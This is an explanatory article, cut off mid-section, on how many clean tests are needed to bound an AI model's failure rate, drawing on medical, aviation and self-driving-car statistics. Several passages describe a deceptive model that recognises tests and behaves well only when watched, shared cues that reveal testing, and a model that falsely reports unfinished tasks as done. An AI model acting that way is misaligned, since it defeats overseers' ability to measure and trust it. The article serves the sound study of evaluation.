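# How many tests it takes to trust that an AI model is aligned

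## What a clean test result says about the failure rate

Alignment testing is the practice of running an AI model through prepared tasks to check whether it behaves as its developer intends. Most of the models tested are large language models, which produce text in response to text. Many now also work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools on a user's behalf. Developers run thousands of tests before a release and look for behaviour such as deceiving users, sabotaging human monitoring of the model, or seeking power. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives all three as examples. Often the tests find no such behaviour. How much a developer may conclude from that is partly a question of elementary statistics. These statistics are older than AI, since surgeons and reliability engineers have long had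 to interpret records that contain no accidents.

Here, a model is aligned with respect to some kind of misbehaviour to the extent that it does not misbehave in that way when people use it. A failure is one instance of the misbehaviour that the tests look for. "Alignment" has wider meanings, including disputed ones about whose intentions a model should serve, but this narrow one is enough for counting tests.

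*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure rate formally. Each test begins with an input, which may be a single request or, for an agent, a whole working environment. The model produces an output, partly at random, and a function scores it 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it does not. In practice, a person or another program, called the grader, does the scoring. The inputs come from the deployment distribution, which is the range of situations the model meets in real use and how often each occurs. The failure rate, written p, is the probability that a single interaction from that distribution produces a failure.

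The value of p depends on what counts as a single interaction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and found four prompts with a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The failure rate per prompt is therefore 4 in 328. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because the report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

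### The zero-failure formula

A model with failure rate p gets through one test cleanly with probability 1 − p. Suppose the tests are independent, so that, given the failure rate, the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. The probability that all n tests are clean is then

(1 − p)^n

For a model that fails once in 100 interactions, this comes to about 90% for ten tests, 37% for a hundred, and just under 5% for 299. A developer who sees 299 clean tests can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or more at the conventional 95% confidence level, since a model that bad would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of clean tests needed for any other rate:

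n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is rounded up. Solving for p instead gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The rule came into common use through a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) brought it to the attention of surgeons. The 1995 paper applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a death or a lost limb from injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the rate of such outcomes ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on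 the size of the series. The rule is a close approximation even for small numbers of cases. After 20 cases without an event, it gives an upper bound of 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
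| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | about 461 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, but each tenfold reduction in the tolerable failure rate takes ten times as many.

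Public test suites belong near the top of this table. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items, and Kaur calculates that a clean run through it bounds the failure rate at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 interactions would pass all 520 items 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time. The largest of the eight suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 items, and the model that fails once in 1,000 interactions would still pass all of them about one time in eight.

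How reassuring a bound is depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests, all clean, and then releases the model to users who hold a million conversations with it every day. The upper bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, so the test results are compatible with anything from zero to about 1,000 failures a day. Kim, Gu and colleagues, who study the reliability of language models, make the same point about benchmark scores, noting that a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time still fails 1,000 times in a million queries. Anthropic says a deployed model could receive billions of queries a day. At one billion, the same 3,000 clean tests would be compatible with up to about a million failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, a developer needs about three times as many clean tests as the model has conversations in a day.

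Estimating a rare failure rate takes even more tests than putting an upper bound on it. About 300,000 clean tests rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating it with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million tests.

### When a test does fail

A single failure raises the bound, but the test record is still useful. In the reliability handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, a table gives the factors that replace the 3 in the rule of three. At 95% confidence, the factor is 4.74 after one failure and 6.30 after two. NIST made the table for machine tests measured in hours of running time, but when failures are rare, the number of tests can replace the hours. With 3,000 tests, one failure raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, and two failures raise it to about 1 in 480. A developer who wants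 a bound of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,740 tests to allow for one failure, or 6,300 to allow for two.

The same table applies when reviewers need more than one sighting to notice a problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats misalignment as a collection of types, each with its own prevalence in use, and assumes that an audit will reliably find a new type only if it appears at least ten times in the sample. For a single type, the NIST factor is then 15.70 (the entry for nine failures) instead of 3. In a sample of 3,000 conversations, a type that occurs less often than about once in 190 could escape such an audit. Looking for several types at once raises this threshold.

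All of these factors assume that the developer fixes the number of tests and the number of permitted failures in advance. Suppose a developer plans 3,000 tests, extends the run to 4,740 after one failure and to 6,300 after a second, and accepts the model as soon as it meets any of these bounds. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then has about a 9% chance of being accepted, rather than the 5% the developer believed. Li and colleagues devised a procedure that avoids this error. Its bound remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops, but it applies to a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not seen before.

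Developers also tend to fix the failures they find. A fixed model is strictly a different model, so the tests the old one passed count in its favour only if the fix changed nothing else that matters.

### Confidence is not probability

The 95% in a 95% bound describes the method used to calculate it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if people calculated such intervals repeatedly, in cases where all the assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Any one interval either contains it or does not. The bound therefore does not give a 95% probability that the model is safe, and even a model that meets the bound may be far from safe if it fails 1,000 times a day. Reading the 95% as a probability about one particular result is a mistake common enough to have a name, the "Fundamental Confidence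 Fallacy", which *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces to confusing what is known before the data come in with what is known afterwards. Experience does little to prevent the mistake, according to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

The probability that a model with a clean record is faultless depends on how common faultless models are, so it can be far from the 95% confidence level of the bound. In an invented example, 1,000 models are each given 2,995 tests. Of these models, 900 fail once in every 1,000 interactions and 100 never fail. All 100 faultless models pass, as do about 45 of the others, since each of those has a 5% chance of passing. Of the 145 models with clean records, 69% are therefore faultless. If 900 models are faultless and 100 fail, the tests and the 95% bound stay the same, but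 about 905 models pass and more than 99% of those are faultless.

Getting from a clean record to a probability requires a prior, which is the probability given to the claim before the tests. The evidence turns the prior into a posterior, the probability afterwards. The choice of prior can matter more than the data. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. With a prior centred on the older agent's known risk of 0.15%, they find a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below 0.11%.

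Kaur measures how far a clean record should shift a person's beliefs, whatever they were to start with, by comparing two hypotheses about a model, one with twice the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean tests cut the odds on the worse hypothesis to about 7% of their starting value. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same tests cut the odds only to 77%. A clean record of a given length is therefore weaker evidence when failures are rarer.

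### What the count assumes

The numbers in the table hold if the tests are independent and resemble real use, and if the model does not change its behavior when tested. The test results alone don't show whether these conditions are met.

Test results are not independent when a suite contains many versions of the same item. A model that handles one request properly will probably handle a light rewording of it too, so fifty rewordings provide less evidence than fifty unrelated requests.

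The tests' resemblance to real use is more fundamental. A clean run bounds the failure rate on the kind of input the tests contain, but Kaur points out that without some further assumption it places no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment, because the model's failures might all occur on inputs that are rare in the tests and common in real use. If every test is in English, for instance, a model could pass ten thousand of them and still fail in every Portuguese conversation.

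Kaur measured this gap by comparing the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public suite, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of word overlap, the suites' prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The suites imitate deliberate attacks and the real queries were ordinary ones, so the difference does not show that the suites are badly made. They might be close to actual attack traffic, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of it.

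Agents pose a further difficulty because the risk in deployment often concerns a long series of attempts, while each test covers a single step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start the agent at each stage ten times, and it never gets past the stage, which here is the clean result. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 in 100. If every failed attempt in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these forty results cover at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they cover only 10. Both figures depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which the tests do not check. It holds that, whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in deployment than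 it was from the testers' prepared starting point.

The remaining assumption is that the model does not react to being tested. This issue does not arise in surgery or X-ray imaging, but a language model may recognise a test from its wording. The main worry is a deceptive model, whose aims conflict with its developer's and which behaves well when it believes it is being tested. If such a model recognises every test, the probability of n clean results is 1 for every n, however often it would fail in use. A trustworthy model would produce the same results, so they cannot distinguish the two. If the deceptive model recognises only some tests, clean results still provide some evidence, but it is weaker. A model without hidden aims can also appear better than it is if it is more careful in settings that look like tests.

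### Frequency, possibility and disposition

The failure rate measures only how often a model fails across its deployment distribution, and people who ask whether a model is aligned often want to know something else.

Testers may want to know whether any prompt can make the model fail in a given way. Clean tests are nearly useless for this. Kaur observes that when a failure is rare, a model capable of it is almost as likely to pass every test as a model incapable of it. But one failure that testers can reproduce is strong evidence. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, such a finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the failure by about 100. When a single failure would be a disaster, whether the model is capable of it may be the most important question, though a yes doesn't establish how likely the disaster is.

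Or they may want to know what the model is disposed to do, including under conditions that have not yet come up. Imagine two models that each fail in one conversation out of 1,000. The first fails at random, reporting a task as finished when it is not. The second makes the same false report whenever a certain company is mentioned, which happens in one conversation out of 1,000. Each model has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests from the deployment distribution. But anyone who learns the company's name can make the second model fail at will, and if the company becomes a customer, the model will fail in nearly all of that company's conversations.

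## Flight software and the limits of failure-free testing

Ordinary software fails in much the same way as the model that misreports its work whenever a certain company comes up. A program that has failed on some input will fail again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, and it will pass every test that leaves them out. Nobody knows beforehand which circumstances these are, and weather, pilots and other machines supply the inputs in an unpredictable order. The failures therefore look random, and engineers can give software a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Engineers faced the sample-size problem long before anyone tested language models, with programs that had no aims and did not behave better when tested.

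### One failure in a billion

A long-standing requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. A limit this strict makes sense for a large fleet. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that if a system only just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

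In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing such requirements imply. The two NASA engineers considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10^−9) ≈ 10^10 hours

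With one copy on test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With ten copies it would take 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence takes three times the average wait, so the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 342 years without a failure.

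Testing faster than real time helps only if the system seldom has to act. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second. If a system received one input an hour instead, and each test still took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 32 years. At one input a month, it would shrink to 16 days. Developers can shorten the wait for language models by running many copies at once, though each test still costs money. The number of tests needed still grows with the number of conversations in which the model must not fail.

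Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the grader then mattered more. If the grader misses half of all failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. A million clean tests put no bound on the rate of a kind of failure that the grader never recognises.

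### Extrapolating from fixes and from spare versions

When a program fails a test, engineers usually find the bug, repair it and test again, so the failure rate tends to drop as testing goes on. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this record and extends it to try to estimate a failure rate too low to observe. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair, 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, these points roughly form a straight line. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour requirement comes to 2.78 × 10^−15 per input, and the extended line drops below that level once the programmers have removed 23 bugs.

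But they have to find those 23 bugs first. The last one would cause a failure about once in 10^14 inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Butler and Finelli also considered a slow system that receives one input a minute, which engineers can test 1,000 times faster than real time. The last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years to appear. These figures assume that the straight line continues far beyond the data. For the program described above, it has to continue for more than seven orders of magnitude at one input a minute, and more than eleven at ten inputs a second.

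Littlewood and Strigini expect slow progress whatever curve one fits, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early. Later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often and take longer to find. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. An IBM researcher found that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

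Another way to extrapolate is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in 10^12. Testers can measure the first rate and calculate the second from it. Knight and Leveson checked the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more coincident failures than independence would produce. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

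A feasible test also can't show that the versions are independent enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. Developers who use several AI models to check one another face the same problem, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

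### Belief before and after a clean record

Suppose a program has run for a period t₀ without failing. Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely it is to run for a further period t. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and described the observer's prior with two numbers, a and b. Roughly speaking, the prior carries as much weight as having already seen a failures in b hours. The probability of surviving the further period is then

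((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

If an observer considers every failure rate equally plausible, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give the program an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000, and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion.

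A stronger prior can justify much more confidence after the same test, but most of that confidence then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that a program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and that testers can run it for only 1,000. They look for values of a and b that would let an observer reach 50% after a test with no failures. One such pair is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, but an observer with this prior would have given the program a 46% chance before the test began. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the observer starts at 49.9%, so the test adds only about a tenth of a percentage point.

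Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after 1,000 failure-free hours must have believed in it at the start. Their formula allows a little more learning than that. With b = 1 and a just over 0.1, the probability of surviving a million hours starts at 25% and rises to 50% after the same test. An observer with this prior thinks the program is probably either very bad or very good, and gives it an even chance of failing in the first 1,000 hours. Passing the test makes a glaring fault much less likely, but the confidence that a program without one will last a million hours still comes from the prior.

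The most obvious source of a strong prior is the way the developers work. Aviation authorities took this approach. Their guidelines for airborne software describe good practice and documentation. They set no numerical limit on the probability of software errors, because the available methods did not yield trustworthy figures. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

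Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a good track record is worth. Suppose a development method has produced n systems, all of which met their reliability requirement, and the observer began with no opinion about the method. The probability that the next system will also meet its requirement is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula gives 86% after five successes out of five, 95% after twenty out of twenty, and 99% after 98 out of 98. It also assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones and that somebody knows the earlier systems were that reliable. Engineers have no agreed measure of similarity between programs. An AI developer with a handful of earlier models, each larger than the last and none with a known rate of rare failures, can justify at most a small value of n.

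### Conservative Bayesian inference and self-driving cars

Few experts can say how probable they consider every possible failure rate. If they have to supply a complete prior, the details they invent may determine the result, particularly when the tests have produced no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, experts state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the prior that leads to the worst conclusion among all those consistent with these beliefs.

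In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues described an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. In one example, an expert is 99% confident that a program fails on at most 1 in 2,000 of the occasions when it has to act. The worst prior consistent with this puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 1% on a program that always fails, so the chance of failure on the next occasion is about 1 in 95. After 50 tests without a failure, the worst-case chance is only about 1 in 1,750, because a program that fails often would be unlikely to pass them all.

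Further tests bring the figure closer to 1 in 2,000 but never below it. The expert has not said how likely the better failure rates are, so the method always allows for the possibility that the program is no better than 1 in 2,000. The limit disappears if the expert gives any nonzero probability to the program having no faults. Enough failure-free tests can then bring the expected failure rate arbitrarily close to zero. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably do this for a simple program with a formal proof of correctness. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules it out for self-driving cars, because they rely on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task.

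Self-driving cars have become the standard example in this literature, largely because of *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In it, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the record of American drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

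| What the test drive should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

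The figures in the last row also give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The same fleet could meet the first standard for crashes in a month. Road testing can therefore settle a claim about crashes, which are common and mostly minor, long before it can settle one about deaths.

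*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to the 275-million-mile case. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. To become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor then needs only 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts 10% confident needs 476 million.

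The difference comes from the assessors' starting odds. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The first assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the test drive has to multiply the odds by about 2. The second starts at 1 to 9, so it has to multiply them by 171. In both cases, the worst prior is one in which cars that miss the target of being 100 times safer are almost exactly as dangerous as human drivers, because those are the unacceptable cars that a clean record is least able to rule out.

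The saving of about 200 million miles depends on whether the 90% prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues say that such confidence could come from simulations or from checks on a simple backup system, but they leave open how to justify a belief strong enough for the safety levels people now want from self-driving cars. Even with that belief, no amount of driving can support a claim that the cars are more than 100 times safer than human drivers, because the prior gives no support for that claim.

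A cautious prior does not make up for poor records either. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to intervene in an autonomous car's driving. Such software can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They found that if the log records only that a failure occurred, not which kind, an assessor who tries to use the log conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

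### Retesting after a change

These calculations all assume that the system stays the same, but a repair changes it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount. To trust the new version as much as the old one, engineers need high confidence that the repair did no harm. The only way Littlewood and Strigini see to get that confidence is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. In some large systems, reliability eventually stops improving because the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

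If the new version is probably no worse than the old one, discarding the old record entirely would waste information. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note that assessors have long used an old system's record to judge its replacement. They add that assessors have typically done this for mechanical and hardware systems, and that such arguments are harder to make for software.

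Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing a new version of a self-driving car needs if the old version has already driven the 69 million miles that the more confident assessor required. If that assessor is certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death to support the same claim of human-level safety. At 80%, it needs around 170 million, well over twice what the old version needed.

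This last result holds even though the old version has a clean record and the assessor has good reason to think the new one is at least as safe, because there is still a 20% chance that the new one is worse. Under the worst prior, if the new version is worse, the old one was almost perfect and the new one falls just short of the required standard. The old version's clean miles are what one would expect in that case, so only tests of the new version can make it less likely. Past a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version even increases the number of miles that the new one needs.

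A system that has steadily improved still needs to be retested. Companies that test self-driving cars report how often a human driver has to take over, and the rate has tended to fall over the years. Zhao and colleagues accept that this trend can help in planning tests, but not that it is evidence that the latest version is safe. The last update could be harmful even if updates have improved the cars on average, and the trend would not reveal the harm until failures began to appear. The takeover rate also depends on the human drivers, who may pay less attention as the cars improve.

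The conditions of use can change as well as the system. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. If they assume 90% confidence that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean driving scenarios from the old season count as much as about 120 from the new one. They count retraining a model as the same kind of change, but they keep the car's software fixed in their calculation and leave software updates to future work.

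That case matters most for a language model, because developers often respond to a failed test with more training. In the self-driving example, the difference between 99% and 80% confidence that the new version was no worse came to about 150 million miles.

### Simple designs, small changes and long service

Some complex systems have nevertheless earned a reputation for extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention the US Bell telephone switches, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990. Apart from testing, engineers have based their confidence in such systems mainly on simple designs, small changes between versions and long service records.

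Engineers can examine a simple design and argue that it contains no faults. They can do little of this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a design derived step by step from the requirements. Zhao and colleagues say that this makes failure probabilities even harder to estimate than for conventional software. Formal proof does not solve the problem, because it needs an exact statement of what the system must do. Engineers can write "the valve closes when the pressure exceeds this value", but nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means not to deceive a user.

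A separate, simpler system can instead guard against failures of the complex one. At the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, the emergency shutdown software had to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 occasions. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Later testing under realistic conditions supported the weaker figure with high confidence. Bishop and colleagues, who describe the case, note that this requirement was modest compared with those in aviation.

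Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, in which a simple system without machine learning brings the car to a safe stop. Some AI agents can have such a guard too. For example, a short program can block any payment above a fixed sum, whatever the model's reasons. But a guard that checks whether a model's research summary is honest would have to understand the research, and would probably be another neural network. Even a simple guard needs to be rechecked when the main model changes, because the new model may fail in ways that the guard handles less well.

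Small changes help when engineers can redesign and test one part and show that the rest of the system works as before, which requires the parts to interact in simple, well-understood ways. Further training can alter many of a neural network's parameters at once, and the same parameters contribute to many kinds of behaviour. Keeping the training run short does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Rerunning the old tests will catch some of the damage, but passing them again has the same limits as any clean test record.

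A long service record is the easiest supporting evidence for a popular language model to acquire. A model that holds a million conversations a day reaches 30 million in a month. If the developer could check all of them and found no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 10 million, far lower than most pre-release testing could reach. But the developer has to recognise failures in ordinary use, where nobody has prepared the right answers, and has to keep the model unchanged while the record builds up. The record also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model, because it depends on users having already borne the risk.

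Engineers can limit that risk by releasing a system in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme for self-driving cars in which a small deployment keeps the initial risk low, and each period of safe operation justifies a larger deployment in the next. The scheme suits accidents that happen one at a time and in proportion to the distance driven. It offers much less protection if a single failure could be catastrophic, or if the system behaves differently once the deployment is large.

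## A test suite whose items are not independent

A car on a 275-million-mile test drive keeps encountering new roads and weather, whereas testers can give a language model the same prompt ten times in a minute. The ten responses are not ten independent tests, even though they will usually differ because the model generates text partly at random.

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 prompts, samples ten responses to each, and finds no failures. If the 10,000 responses were independent tests, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/10,000, or 0.03%. But a prompt that produces one bad response is likely to produce another. If all ten responses to a prompt always came out the same way, the suite would amount to only 1,000 tests, and the bound would be 0.3%.

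### Ten samples of one prompt

Most suites fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the position with an intraclass correlation, written r here. It is 0 if two responses to the same prompt have no more in common than responses to different prompts, and 1 if they always agree. When failures are rare, r is roughly the probability that a second response to a prompt contains a failure, given that the first one did. With m samples per prompt, the design effect is

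1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests the suite is equivalent to. With ten samples per prompt and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 1,800 independent tests, and the bound is 0.17%. With r = 1, they are equivalent to 1,000.

Sampling the same prompts more times soon stops helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective number of observations per item cannot exceed 1/r. If r is 0.5, that limit is two, so the 1,000 prompts are worth at most 2,000 tests, even if the developer samples each one a million times. Sampling 10,000 unrelated prompts once each would cost about as much as the original suite and would justify the 0.03% bound.

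Kaur warns that using the design effect in this way is a rough approximation, because it corrects a variance, not the probability of a clean record. The same r can describe different patterns of failure. If a few prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, r is about 0.5, ten samples expose nearly every weak prompt, and the bound is 0.15%. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the failure probability varies smoothly from prompt to prompt. With r = 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 0.10%. The simple formula's bound is therefore somewhat too high in this example.

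Real models show strong correlation. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports tests of two models on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With five samples per prompt, 7.5% of responses from one model, Qwen, were unsafe, and all of them came from just 771 prompts. The same number of failures scattered at random would have fallen on about 1,840 prompts. The other 4,923 prompts produced no failures in five samples, but 16% of them produced at least one when the researchers drew 150 samples per prompt. The overall rate of unsafe responses hardly changed. Five samples per prompt were enough to estimate how often Qwen failed on this benchmark, but not to establish that any particular prompt was safe. That depends on the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a failure on a given sample.

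Testers sometimes make the responses more uniform by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against this unless testers are studying the lower temperature itself, because it changes the model's behaviour. A lower temperature also tends to push r towards 1, so repeated samples add less information.

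A developer cannot estimate r from a record with no failures. Since r concerns what happens after a first failure, 10,000 clean responses are compatible with any value from 0 to 1. The developer could instead estimate r from an earlier version of the model that did fail, or from other models given the same prompts. Without such evidence, it is safest to assume that r is 1 and count prompts rather than responses.

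NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on the items in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar items. The 0.03% bound still holds for the average failure rate on these 1,000 prompts, whatever r is, because all the samples count in full. For new prompts of the same kind, the bound could be as high as 0.3%. A release decision depends on the bound for new prompts, because users write their own.

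### Prompts from a common source

Even the 0.3% bound assumes that the prompts are independent. Test writers often make many prompts from one template by changing names, numbers or other details. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of this on school mathematics problems. The correlation between variants of one template was 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Error bars that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time, instead of the intended 95%.

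A common source sometimes matters much less than this. In a coding benchmark, Qiu found a correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same software repository. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the example came from 100 templates with ten variants each, and the developer counts each prompt once. At a correlation of 0.04, the prompts would be worth about 735 independent tests, with a bound of 0.4%. At 0.74, they would be worth about 130, with a bound of 2.3%. The developer can't tell from a run with no failures which correlation is closer to the true one.

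Failures can also cluster within a template. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on very large numbers of variants and found cases where one detail accounted for most of the errors. In a problem about juggling, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester could change the juggler's name hundreds of times without learning anything about this weakness.

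Prompts from a single generating model are also likely to be related, since the model may reuse the same few scenarios and phrases. They may even share a cue that lets the tested model detect that it is being tested. A weak correlation matters a great deal when it extends across the whole suite. By the design-effect formula, a correlation of 0.01 among all 1,000 prompts would make them worth about 91 independent tests.

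If one generator wrote every prompt, further analysis of the same suite won't reveal the problem. Qiu tried a common remedy on the coding benchmark, estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, there was nothing else to resample, and the intervals never contained the true score. Qiu did better using data from ten earlier systems, predicting the typical spread of scores for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. The correlation still varied about tenfold between systems, so an estimate based on other systems can be very inaccurate for any one system. For prompts by a single generator, the equivalent step is to have other generators, or people, write part of the suite.

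### Errors by the grader

So far the example has assumed that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises by a quarter, from 0.3% to 0.375% when counting prompts.

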